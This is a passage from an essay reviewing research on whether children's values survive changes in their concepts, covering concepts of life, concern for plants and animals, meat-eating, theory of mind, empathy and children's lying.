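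Values are thus least stable in the early school years, when children are also rebuilding their theory of biology. Conceptual change could explain this instability, but so could younger children's less consistent test answers or the change in their surroundings when they start school. These studies were designed to track values, and they don't show whether a child's scores changed at the same time as her concepts.

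*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultural groups, offers a hint about which children change most. Young people whose values fitted together poorly at the start, for instance because they gave similar importance to conflicting values, later changed more. The researchers think inner conflict pushes people to revise their priorities. Careless answers could produce some of the same effect, because a child who ticks boxes at random looks incoherent the first time and seems to have changed by the second.

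Behaviour may also help to restore a value that has weakened. In the Swiss study, children whose teachers rated them as more supportive valued caring about others slightly more a few months later than the general trend would predict. One explanation is that children learn what they value partly by noticing what they do. If so, a girl who keeps feeding and walking her dog out of habit could regain her affection for him without an adult teaching it again. But the study didn't change anyone's behaviour to test whether their values would change too.

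### Early concepts that stay in use

All of this assumes that the child's early concepts are gone. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) argue in *Bundles of Contradiction* that people often keep them alongside the later ones. When educated adults have to decide quickly whether something is alive, they take longer for plants than for animals, as though they still had to overrule the preschooler's view that plants are not alive because they are inactive.

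Shtulman found the same pattern outside biology too. He and a colleague asked college-educated adults to judge statements about five concepts in each of ten fields, including astronomy, genetics and fractions. Some statements, such as "the moon goes round the Earth", had the same answer in science and in everyday intuition. Others, such as "the sun goes round the Earth", had different answers. People were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten fields. Science professors made fewer mistakes than undergraduates on these statements but were no faster, even after decades in their field.

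This kind of delay is indirect evidence, and Shtulman and Lombrozo acknowledge that it could come from conflicts within a single theory or from fragments of old ideas. They think the early theories last mainly because they remain useful. The idea that giraffes have long necks in order to reach leaves is bad evolutionary theory, but it is quick to apply and often good enough. The same would be true of the girl's everyday idea of her dog, which is all she needs to look after him.

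These experiments measure what people judge to be true, not what they care about. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe an experiment by Eugene Subbotsky that comes closer, because the participants had something to lose. He showed adults a wooden box in which a stamp appeared to be damaged after a "magic spell". All said it was a trick, yet a third refused to put their driving licence in the box, and two-thirds refused to risk their passport. An idea that people reject can evidently still guide how they protect what matters to them, although some participants may just have been wary of an unexplained trick.

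Alzheimer's disease can show what remains when later knowledge breaks down. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon asked 24 patients, 20 healthy older people and 20 young adults whether each of 20 things was alive. The list included animals, plants, natural phenomena such as fire and wind, and objects such as a lamp and a pencil. Piaget had found that young children often attribute life to things that aren't alive, which he called animism. In this study, 71 per cent of the patients did so at least once, compared with 30 per cent of the healthy older people and 5 per cent of the young adults. Half of the patients said at least one manufactured object was alive.

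The patients' answers followed a pattern. All of them said that the four animals were alive, and their mistakes were mostly about things that move or do something. For example, 63 per cent said that fire is alive, but only 4 per cent said that a table is. When asked to name things that are not alive, a third included dead people, animals or plants, much as Carey's preschoolers had. When explaining what being alive means, only 20 per cent of the more impaired patients mentioned a biological property such as eating or growing, compared with 78 per cent of the mildly impaired.

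Zaitchik and Solomon suggest that children first connect the word "alive" with things that act by themselves, that this connection survives underneath the biology they learn later, and that people fall back on it when their knowledge of biology decays. In *Inferring design*, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found that patients with Alzheimer's disease were also more willing than healthy older people to accept childlike explanations, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink.

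The results fit coexistence well but don't prove it. Perhaps the patients no longer had a childhood theory to return to, and guessed from movement because it is the most noticeable thing animals do. The patients were also older than the healthy group, averaging 81 against 74, and age may account for part of the difference. But animism was more common in patients with more severe disease, which suggests that the illness contributed.

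The important question for values is whether a patient who thinks a lamp is alive would mind if somebody smashed it. If so, concern for living things would have followed the early concept, as coexistence predicts. Zaitchik and Solomon asked patients only what was alive. Patients' affection for their dogs wouldn't answer the question, because a dog counts as alive under both the early and later concepts.

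## The concept of life and concern for animals and plants

Many preschoolers say that the sun is alive and that a tree is not. Over the next few years they reverse both answers and so move towards the adult concept of life, whereas the Alzheimer's patients who call a lamp alive have moved away from it. If children's concern for living things depends on what they think is alive, they should stop being concerned for the sun and start being concerned for trees at about the time their answers change. Psychologists have studied the change in the concept for decades, but much of their work on the concern is recent.

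### From agents to living things

Preschoolers asked what it means to be alive often say it means moving or being active. They count people and animals as alive, often add the sun and the wind, and leave out plants. In *The Effect of Executive Function on Biological Reasoning in Young Children*, Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey attribute this pattern to how preschoolers think of animals, as things that act on purpose and make things happen. To these children, being alive means being like an animal in this sense. The sun seems to travel and the wind pushes things, whereas a plant stays in place and does very little.

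Young children can also regard machines as alive. In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) showed 120 Korean children films of a small humanoid robot. Three-year-olds were more likely than five-year-olds to call it alive, even in a film where it stood still and uttered meaningless syllables.

Preschoolers have matching ideas about death and the body. They say that dying means you stop doing things, become invisible, or go away to live under the ground. They think each organ has a single job, unconnected to the others. The heart, for example, is for beating. They realise that people don't run bodily processes on purpose, but have no idea what else could run them.

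According to vitalist biology, a theory held by people in many cultures, air, food and water carry a vital energy or substance that the body has to take in from outside. The lungs hold the air, the stomach breaks the food into tiny pieces, and the heart pumps the blood that carries both to every part of the body. This keeps the body alive, healthy and growing, and the body dies when this process breaks down. A child who holds this theory has reason to group a tree with a dog, because both take in water and grow, and to leave out the sun. She can also tell a dead bird from a stone, since only the bird once had a working body. She used to think of an animal as something that acts, and now thinks of it as a body that needs air, food and water.

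Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues, in *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, say that children begin building the theory at about five or six and don't complete it until ten to twelve, even though it is a central topic in primary school. Zaitchik and colleagues see the first signs in some children at four or five, but more typically at six or seven.

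### Why facts are not enough

Tardiff and colleagues tested 83 five- and six-year-olds to find out why some children develop a biological understanding of life sooner than others. They interviewed each child about what is alive, what happens when someone dies and what the organs do, and combined the answers into a single biology score. They also measured vocabulary, general knowledge, inhibition (the ability to hold back a habitual response) and shifting (the ability to switch between rules or ideas). In one game, children pressed a button on the same side of the screen as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower, with hearts and flowers mixed together. In another, they named as many animals as they could in a minute, which is easier if they switch categories when they run out of ideas, for example from farm animals to pets.

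Age and factual knowledge together accounted for 30 per cent of the differences in biology scores, and shifting and inhibition accounted for another 11 per cent. Working memory and a test of abstract reasoning added almost nothing, so the skills that mattered were more specific than general intelligence. Tardiff and colleagues think a child needs shifting and inhibition because the old idea of animals as agents keeps interfering while she works out the new one. However, the study is correlational, and the link was strongest for the naming game, where children who know more animals and foods also do better. The researchers controlled for general knowledge, but perhaps not completely.

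An earlier training study by Bascandziev and others, which Tardiff and colleagues summarise, is better evidence. The researchers taught children what several organs do, without relating this to life or death. The children then did better in all three interviews, including those about being alive and dying. Children with stronger shifting and inhibition gained more, while vocabulary predicted only how many separate facts about animals a child learned.

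This study comes close to testing whether a value follows a concept, because the researchers changed the children's concept of life within a short period and without praising anyone for kindness. But they measured only what the children understood. If they had also asked the children before and after the lessons how bad it is to trample a flower, they could have seen whether concern for plants changed along with the concept.

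Johnson and Carey's study of adults with Williams syndrome showed that knowing facts isn't enough to build the theory. According to Zaitchik and colleagues, those adults also failed to separate the biological idea of a family from the social one. The syndrome impairs shifting and inhibition, which may be why they never built the theory.

People with Williams syndrome are known for being friendly, even to strangers, but this is only weak evidence that concern for others doesn't need vitalist biology. Friendliness is not the same as concern for someone's welfare, and affection for people may rest on a concept of persons that hardly changes after infancy. Plants would make a more informative test, because an adult who still denies that a tree is alive, but minds when somebody cuts it down for no reason, would be concerned for the tree without having the vitalist concept of life. The interviews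 covered life, death and family, but not what the participants cared about.

### Harm to a flower and a tree

Something like this combination does seem to occur in young children. Earlier researchers had found that young children object to harming plants, and some had concluded that the children must already have a basic idea of living things. Ergazaki and Andriotou, for example, recorded four- and five-year-olds who opposed forest fires on the grounds that "plants can grow like us". In *Environmental judgment in early childhood*, Villarroel (2013) tested both the judgement and the concept in the same 118 children, interviewing four- to seven-year-olds at three state schools in the Basque province of Biscay.

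Each child first looked at six pictures of bad behaviour. Two showed harm to plants, with one character about to step on a flower and another carving a heart into a tree trunk. Two showed bad manners, namely picking one's nose and eating soup so fast that it splashed over the table. In the other two, a child threatened to hit another or took a sweater from someone's schoolbag. Nearly all the children said everything in the pictures was wrong, and only five of the 118 accepted the carving.

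The children then compared the pictures in pairs, the flower with nose-picking and the carving with the soup, and chose the worse one in each pair. Villarroel counted a child as taking harm to plants more seriously only if she chose the plant picture both times. Finally, the children sorted photographs into living and non-living things. Again a child had to get both items of a kind right, such as the tree and the flowers, so a child who guessed would succeed on either test a quarter of the time.

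| Share of children (per cent) | Age 4–5 | Age 5–6 | Age 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted both animals as living | 51 | 75 | 100 |
| Sorted both plants as living | 34 | 50 | 79 |
| Sorted the car and the motor as not living | 43 | 38 | 86 |
| Judged both harms to plants worse than bad manners | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| Judged both wrongs against people worse than bad manners | 46 | 73 | 65 |

The share who knew that plants are living things more than doubled, while the share who took harm to plants seriously hardly changed. Of the 35 youngest children, 21 judged both harms to plants worse than bad manners, but only 12 sorted both plants correctly. So at least nine made the judgement without the concept, and probably more did, because some of the 12 will have guessed. Villarroel noticed that the youngest children seemed puzzled by the sorting task, yet they chose between the pictures readily enough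 to rule out guessing.

If the judgement depended on the concept of life, children who lacked the concept should have made it less often, and the older groups should have made it more often. Villarroel concludes that the judgement and the concept are unrelated at first. He suggests that children react to the pictures with immediate feeling, much as they might to something ugly. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that most moral judgements come from quick emotional responses and that reasons come later. He also points out that picture books very often show living things, and that these books could teach children how to feel about plants before they know what plants are.

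This would also explain why the judgement survived the change in children's understanding of biology. In the model of the girl and her dog, a value is at risk when it depends on a feature that disappears. If a child dislikes seeing a flower crushed because it is pretty, or because her father told her off for crushing one, her judgement doesn't depend on the concept *alive*. She can rebuild that concept completely without changing her judgement. Her value didn't depend on the ontology that changed, so her case isn't evidence about what happens to values that do.

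This result calls for caution, partly because the groups were small. The true difference between the youngest and oldest children could be anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 25, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the concept. For example, Villarroel reports no age difference in the judgements about people either, although the share rose from 46 to 73 per cent between the first two groups. The study also tested different children at each age. The published comparison is between age groups, but comparing children of the same age who did and didn't sort the plants correctly would be more revealing.

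Two pictures are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about concern for plants. Children may object to carving a tree because it involves a knife, which most young children know they mustn't play with, or because the tree may belong to somebody. Villarroel included no picture of damage to a lifeless object, such as a scratched car. If children think scratching a car is worse than picking one's nose, they may simply object to spoiling things. The comparisons also don't measure how strongly each child felt, so a six-year-old who had just learned that trees are alive might mind the carving much more than before and still give the same answer.

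### Whom children care about from four to ten

Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, tested more ages with more pictures and got a different result for trees. They recruited 151 children aged four to ten at a science museum. Each child placed 24 pictures on a mat with three circles, one inside another. Things the child really cared about went in the middle, those she cared about a little went in the next circle, and those she didn't care about at all went in the outer one. The pictures included relatives, a child from another country, a bully, pets, farm animals, insects, plants and household objects.

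Children of every age showed the same overall concern, but they distributed it differently. Older children cared more about trees, sick children and people in wheelchairs, and less about cats and plates. Older children also chose the middle option more often, while younger children tended to care about something a lot or not at all, so the two groups had similar averages.

Neldner and colleagues suggest that older children are more concerned for trees, and less concerned for household objects such as plates, because they are better at telling living things from lifeless ones. We would expect this if the value follows the concept, and it conflicts with Villarroel's reading. The result for trees is fairly solid. With 24 pictures, one or two would be likely to show an apparent age trend by chance. The weak decline for the plate could well be one of them, but the trend for trees was stronger.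 Still, the researchers didn't test whether the children knew that trees are alive. Older children have also heard more at school about looking after the environment, which could raise their concern for trees even if their understanding of biology hadn't changed.

The two studies may also have measured different things. A child can think it wrong to carve a tree without caring much about trees, just as she can think it wrong to take a stranger's sweater. So children could accept the rule against harming plants by four and grow fond of plants later, perhaps by drawing on the new concept. Neldner and colleagues admit that the younger children may have sorted partly by what they knew or liked.

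The decline in concern for cats is harder to connect with biology, because a cat is alive under both the preschooler's concept and the adult one. It was part of a wider pattern. The gap between concern for people and concern for other forms of life nearly tripled on the researchers' scale from the younger children to the older ones, while the gap between pets and farm animals narrowed. Children's concern for people weakly predicted how many of six stickers they would give to a child they didn't know, but their concern for animals and plants didn't predict it.

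In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) used harder choices because they thought that caring about something differs from giving it moral standing. Someone who dislikes people and loves animals, they note, might still feel uneasy about saving an animal instead of a person. They told American children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking and only one could be saved. The boats carried different numbers of people and of dogs or pigs, and the children could also say that they couldn't decide. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children chose the dogs. Most chose ten pigs over one person, while almost all the adults chose one person over 100 dogs or pigs.

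Wilks et al. also offered the children ten plates or ten worms in place of the dogs and excluded anyone who failed both checks, so the children weren't just picking the larger number. In a second study, they asked which boat a Mr X, who always does the right thing, would save. Children again favoured people less than adults did, so their answers apparently expressed a view about what is right and not only a fondness for dogs.

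In Poland, Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) repeated the comparison with 170 children aged six to nine. In a task with toy figures, the children chose which track to send a runaway train down. They also chose whether to give a snack to a person, a dog or a chimpanzee. All of the children attended Catholic religion classes, which the researchers thought might encourage them to rank people above animals. But they too favoured people less than Polish adults did, both when preventing harm and when handing out the snack.

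Neither team found that older children favoured people more than younger children did. In the Polish study, the estimated effect of age was 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.15. These children were in the middle of the years when vitalist biology takes shape and children come to think of animals as organisms rather than agents. Their willingness to save animals apparently stayed the same during this change. However, the studies didn't test the children's understanding of biology, and each child took part only once.

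The widening gap Neldner found between people and animals doesn't fit easily with this, most likely because the studies asked different questions. According to Wilks et al., Sommer and others found that children between four and ten thought hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child, but giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. Children's answers about affection, rescue and harm can evidently change differently over the same years, so a study of one cannot establish that concern for animals in general has persisted.

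### Eating animals

The larger change comes later. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) asked 289 people in Britain how acceptable it is to eat animals. Among children aged 9 to 11, 39 per cent said it was okay or really okay, 20 per cent said it was not, and the rest were in between. The corresponding figures were 70 and 7 per cent among adolescents aged 12 to 17, and 56 and 18 per cent among adults.

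Children also gave different reasons, relying more on the welfare of animals. Adolescents and adults were more likely to say that eating meat is natural or that people need it for their health. Adults in particular mentioned humane slaughter, and they were more likely than children to call eating meat normal. People of all ages were about equally likely to say that meat tastes nice, so the older ones hadn't simply come to like it more. McGuire and colleagues think that as some people grow up, they come to see eating meat as a matter of custom rather than morality.

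The researchers also measured speciesism, the belief that a being's species by itself determines how much it matters morally. A typical item was "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Adolescents scored higher than both adults and children. Children and adults didn't differ reliably. In an earlier study by McGuire and others, however, nine- to eleven-year-olds scored lower than adults. The later comparison is weak evidence against that finding, because it covered only about 200 of the 289 participants and its estimate for children was imprecise.

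*The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 Germans aged 8 to 74, about a quarter of whom were vegetarian or vegan. Children in the two diet groups gave similar answers, and even those who ate meat tended to think it wrong. From about age ten, meat-eaters were more likely to call eating animals acceptable than unacceptable, and from about 17 they were also more likely to score high on speciesism than low. Vegetarians and vegans rejected meat and scored low on speciesism at every age.

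Bagus and colleagues estimated that acceptance of meat-eating rises fastest at age 13.9 and speciesism at 16.8. These estimates are too uncertain to show that teenagers first accept meat and then decide that animals matter less, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the order. The first age could lie anywhere between 9.5 and 24, which is most of the range from 8 to 25 that they searched, and the second between 13.5 and 22.5.

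Differences in how participants were recruited and surveyed add to the doubt. Children and adolescents answered on paper in their classrooms in 2024. The adults had answered online two years earlier, after seeing the survey on social media or, in some cases, in forums for vegetarians and vegans. The two groups also received slightly different versions of the speciesism scale. The switch between methods falls within both estimated ranges, so part of the apparent change in late adolescence may be a difference between pupils in a classroom and adults who volunteer for surveys about animals.

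The comparison between diets has another weakness, which is that people can change what they eat. A vegetarian who comes to think that meat is fine will probably start eating it, and the survey will then count him as a meat-eater. A meat-eater who keeps her childhood objection to eating meat may become a vegetarian. The two groups' views would therefore come to differ even if diet had no influence on anyone's opinion. But only two of the adolescents in the British study said they were vegetarian or vegan, far too few for this sorting to fully explain why opposition was so much rarer among adolescents than among the younger children. Unless those adolescents had always thought differently from today's nine-year-olds, many must have changed their minds and gone on eating meat.

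### Diet, custom and new biology

The gap between concern for people and concern for animals grows with age, most clearly between childhood and adulthood. If learning biology drove this change, the gap should have shrunk, because children who learn biology come to see a person as one animal among many, as Carey and Spelke noted.

The timing also seems wrong for learning biology to cause the changes in attitude, though the estimates are broad. Children have usually completed their vitalist biology by ages ten to twelve, and the best estimates put the changes in attitude several years later. A delayed effect is possible, but meat-eaters and vegetarians presumably learn much the same biology, and only the meat-eaters' judgements change much with age. Their diets and the people around them are more likely causes than anything they learn about cells or digestion.

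People may also change their beliefs about animals' minds, and adults who eat meat tend to play down the intelligence of farm animals. Neldner et al. (2026) asked 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 15 countries whether animals think and feel. Participants generally said that animals do, but denied that animals' thoughts are like human ones. This denial, however, appeared early in every society and stayed stable into adulthood. A belief already present in early childhood can hardly explain why people change their minds in their teens, although teenagers may begin to give it more weight.

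Jared Piazza and others have proposed that young children can love animals and eat them without any sense of conflict because they make mistakes about where meat comes from and their parents are reluctant to tell them. Adolescents learn more about farming and slaughter, and also begin to choose their own meals. They suggest that some adolescents then give up meat, but most find reasons for eating it. In the terms used for conceptual change, learning that bacon was once a pig is only a revision of belief, because the child already had the concepts *bacon* and *pig*.

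Bagus and colleagues note that other explanations fit their data equally well. Many adults have large gaps in their knowledge of factory farming, so knowledge alone is less likely to explain the change. Adolescents might pick up their attitudes from friends, or need to defend their choices once their parents stop choosing for them. Each of these accounts depends on custom, since it assumes that the adolescent lives among people who eat meat. If custom is the cause, the change should be smaller where fewer people eat meat. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Wilks et al. also expect this, and think that the bias towards humans might appear earlier among children who grow up on farms. The studies of rescue and of meat-eating described here come from the United States, Poland, Britain and Germany, where eating meat is the norm, so they can't test either prediction.

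New concepts may still contribute to this change. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza found that only older children and adults valued animals for their usefulness as food, and that only adults considered the capacity to feel when deciding which animals deserve concern. Biology can also provide arguments for eating meat. Someone who says that the body needs the protein in meat is using a version of the vitalist idea that food keeps the body working, and the adolescents in the British study were much readier than the children to argue this way. The theory then helps people justify a change that has other causes.

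Children's concern for animals seems to change at an age when their concept of an animal is fairly settled, while their judgement about plants seems to stay the same even as their concept of a plant changes. Neither result comes from a study that followed the same children over time, but together they make it doubtful that values in this area simply change when the concepts do. A researcher who found that a ten-year-old cared less about animals than she had at five would need to consider what her family and friends eat before attributing the change to her new understanding of biology.

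Hussar and Harris studied American children aged six to ten who had given up meat although their parents ate it, and who said they had done so out of concern for animals. These children changed their diet to fit their values, at an age when most of their classmates felt no conflict between the two. They didn't condemn their classmates, though, and said that anyone who had never committed to giving up meat was free to keep eating it.

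## Theory of mind and care for others

A toddler is mostly concerned for whoever is crying in front of her, whereas the children who gave up meat worried about animals they would never meet. Between these stages, at about four, children learn that people act on what they believe and that a belief can be false. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for an understanding of people in terms of wishes, feelings and beliefs, and they call it representational once it includes false beliefs. Learning about false beliefs changes a child's idea of what a person is. If her concern for people depended on the old idea, she might lose that concern.

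### Maxi's chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard false-belief test in 1983. A child hears about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move, but many three-year-olds say the drawer. The experimenter also asks where the chocolate is now and where Maxi left it. Some children answer both questions correctly but still say Maxi will look in the drawer, so their mistake isn't due to losing track of the story.

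*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies that used this task or a similar one. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months, and from 48 months they did reliably better than chance. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age, so a child of 56 months was right about three times in four. A child guessing between the two places would be right half the time. The youngest children did much worse, which means they definitely expected Maxi to go where the chocolate really was.

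Wellman and colleagues found no version of the false-belief task simple enough to bring younger children above chance. This counts against critics who had argued that these children understand false beliefs but find the task confusing. It made no difference whether Maxi was a doll or a real person, or whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. Children did better if somebody moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, or if they helped to move it themselves, but this helped older and younger children about equally, so the difference between them remained. Children were also as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs as at working out other people's, which fits Gopnik and Astington's sweet-box experiment.

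Wellman and colleagues conclude that this is real conceptual change. A three-year-old can think of a person as wanting something in the world, but not yet as having a picture of the world that may be wrong. Carey and Spelke thought it more likely that children enrich a core system.

It is also unclear what four-year-olds who pass the false-belief task have understood. Once children pass it, they begin to fail the easier true-belief task, saying that a character who knows where something is will look in the wrong place. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) compares two explanations. Four-year-olds may use a rule of thumb, that people who saw what happened will succeed and everyone else will fail, without thinking about beliefs. Or they may understand beliefs but be confused by a question whose answer seems too obvious to ask for. If they are using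 the rule of thumb, the conceptual change comes later than the standard test suggests.

### Whether infants already understand belief

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants expect people to act on false beliefs. In their experiment, described in *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, an actor hid a toy, and it moved to a new place in her absence. The infants looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched where she had left it, as if they were surprised that she searched in the right place. Other experiments seemed to support this finding. For example, Woo (2022) reports in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that toddlers evaluate people by what they meant to do, even when a false belief spoils the result.

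There are simpler explanations for the looking times. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, infants might be using the rule that people go where they last saw something, or they might track what somebody has seen without contrasting it with what they themselves know.

Several of the findings have also been hard to repeat. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and others reported that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person is about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this in two experiments. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed the original films to 160 toddlers, with two of the original researchers on the team.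 Only about half of the toddlers looked towards where the actor was about to act. This is a problem for the method itself, because a child who doesn't look ahead can't show what she thinks the actor believes. Kaltefleiter (2022) repeated a related task with the same 185 children at two, three and four. At every age, they did better than chance in one false-belief scene and worse than chance in the other.

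The largest test comes from ManyBabies, a network of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiments in many laboratories. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) began by testing whether viewers distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't, which is simpler than understanding false belief. In their cartoons of a chase, one character hides and the other either knows where or doesn't. The 703 adults expected the chaser to go to the correct exit only if it knew. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, expected it to go there either way, and Zimmer, who worked on the project, notes that the toddlers looked at that exit more when the chaser did not know.

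This doesn't prove that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look may mean surprise, interest or confusion, and that testing more babies doesn't reveal which. But the case for an early understanding of false belief is weaker than it was in 2007. If that case had held up, there might be no conceptual change in the preschool years for children's concern for others to survive.

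### Concern and helping before the age of two

Researchers often measure concern in infants by having an adult pretend to be hurt. For *Caring babies* (2020), Davidov, Paz and colleagues visited 165 Israeli infants at home at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. The experimenter pretended to bang her knee and acted as if in pain for a minute, avoiding the infant's eyes so as not to invite a response. The mother did the same with her finger while playing with a pounding toy, and the infants also watched a video of a crying baby. On scales from 0 to 3, observers separately rated each infant's concern (a sad or sober face turned to the victim), efforts to find out what was wrong, own distress, and attempts to help.

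Some infants showed concern for others at three months. Concern grew only a little with age and levelled off in the second year, while attempts to help, such as patting the victim or handing over a toy, increased quickly. Infants who showed more concern at three to six months also made more attempts to help at 18 months.

Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, doubt that the youngest infants were concerned, because many of the signs were slight changes in expression, and a furrowed brow can also mean surprise. They followed 127 infants from 6 to 18 months and added a scene in which the experimenter laughed instead of crying. In the first year, the infants responded to laughter and pain in much the same way. At six months, those who scored high on concern also tended to be distressed themselves, as though they had caught the other person's mood.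 The infants did not clearly respond to pain in particular until the second year. Paulus and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and others that also places the change in the second year. It followed children's reactions to distress at home and to strangers who pretended to be in pain, and found more concern and helping among children who could recognise themselves in a mirror.

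Both teams agree that most children can show concern by 18 months, at least two years before they pass the false-belief task. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that children of this age will also fetch an object an adult can't reach or clear an obstacle out of the way. In 2007 they found the same in 14-month-olds. To help in these ways, a child has to see that the adult wants something and can't get it, but she doesn't need to know that he could be wrong about where it is.

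However, toddlers don't reliably show concern for others in distress. Macmillan's *Prosocial Behavior*, a textbook chapter, cites a study in which children aged 16 to 33 months responded to another child's distress with concern or comfort only about 20 per cent of the time. Some children who see somebody upset seek comfort from a parent instead. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, a 2011 study of 37 infants, found that attempts to help were rare in the first year. With rates this low, concern has plenty of room to grow after the age of two, so a researcher can't treat a toddler's level of concern as final and check only whether it lasts.

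### How far care depends on the new concept

Children with a better theory of mind help and comfort others only slightly more. Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of .19 between theory of mind and prosocial behavior. At that strength, about 56 of every 100 children with an above-average theory of mind would also be above average in helpfulness, compared with about 50 if the two were unrelated. If understanding beliefs made children care, the difference should be much larger.

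The association was about equally strong for helping, comforting and cooperating. It was also about the same whether or not the test involved false beliefs. This second result is more informative, because if the concept of false belief mattered for caring, tests of it should predict children's behaviour better than tests of recognising feelings. However, Imuta and colleagues found a slightly stronger association from the age of six, when nearly all children can pass Maxi's task and differ mainly in subtler skills.

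*Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures from a smaller set of studies, with a correlation of .24 overall and .19 for children aged six and under. Empathy was a better predictor, at .36. The comparison is loose, because the empathy figure comes from a different set of studies, and questionnaires about empathy and kindness may contain nearly the same questions. Still, the difference suggests that how children respond to other people's feelings matters more than how well they reason about other people's thoughts.

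None of this shows whether a child's own concern changes when she begins to understand false belief. The long-term studies of concern miss the period when this understanding usually develops. Paz, Davidov and colleagues, in *Developmental trajectories of empathic concern in infancy*, followed the Israeli children until age three, when most children still fail Maxi's task. Eisenberg's 19-year study of sharing began at four or five, when many already pass it. Kaltefleiter's schedule, with visits at two, three and four, would be suitable if each visit included a scene with someone in distress.

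### Honesty and the option to lie

Suppose a girl wants Maxi to have his chocolate. At three, she sees nothing to do, because she expects him to walk straight to the drawer. At five, she knows he will go to the wrong place and calls out to him. She has become more helpful, although she cares no more about Maxi than before. In the earlier model, her weights are the same and only the features have changed. She could now also keep quiet, or tell him it is in the cupboard, and eat the chocolate herself.

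*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) showed that children do take this second option. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. Each child chose a favourite sticker, which she could keep only if she won ten sweets in a game of hide-and-seek. She hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by pointing to the empty one. The researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds and so lost every one.

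Randomly chosen children then had six lessons, one every other day, about what other people believe. They learned, for instance, that somebody who hasn't looked inside a pencil box will expect pencils, even if it holds something else. The other children practised reasoning about quantities and physical things. Afterwards, the children who had learned about beliefs were more likely to lie in the game, and the difference was still there a month later. Because the lessons were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than any correlation between theory of mind and kindness.

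It is simpler to suppose that the children had wanted the sticker all along, and saw how to get it once they understood other minds, than that they stopped valuing honesty. Ding and colleagues describe them as having been unable to lie, which is plausible given that they lost ten times in a row with a favourite sticker at stake. If so, their earlier honesty did not show that they valued the truth, because a child's honesty can show this only if she is able to deceive. Children who preferred honesty to stickers would also have lost every round, but we would then have to explain why lessons about pencil boxes changed their preference.

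Some evidence points the other way, since other children lie at two or three, before they could pass the standard task. Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989), in *Small-scale deceit*, used a hide-and-seek board game with 50 children between two and a half and five, and disputed the view that children under four cannot mislead anyone. If they are right, some of the truthful three-year-olds may have been able to lie and chosen not to. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that both groups in Ding's experiment lied increasingly often over six days of testing. The children without the lessons were evidently learning too, perhaps just from playing.

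Hide-and-seek is also a poor test of honesty, because misleading the seeker is part of the fun. A child who points to the wrong cup may still think lying is wrong outside the game. To find out whether the lessons weakened children's concern for others, researchers could give the same children a chance, before and after the lessons, to tell a lie that would get another child into trouble. If they refused both times, that concern would have survived even as they got better at deceiving people.

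Children can also use their understanding of other minds to be kind. Gao and colleagues gave nine- and ten-year-olds in China a disappointing present and noted who pretended to like it. The 66 children who completed the study had all told the truth at first. Some of them then had four weekly lessons about stories involving misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than the others to lie to spare the giver's feelings, though the effect had faded after six months. The lessons included questions about how one character could change what another thinks, so the children had practised a skill that is useful for both kind and selfish lies. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which theory of mind was about as closely associated with kind lies as with selfish ones.

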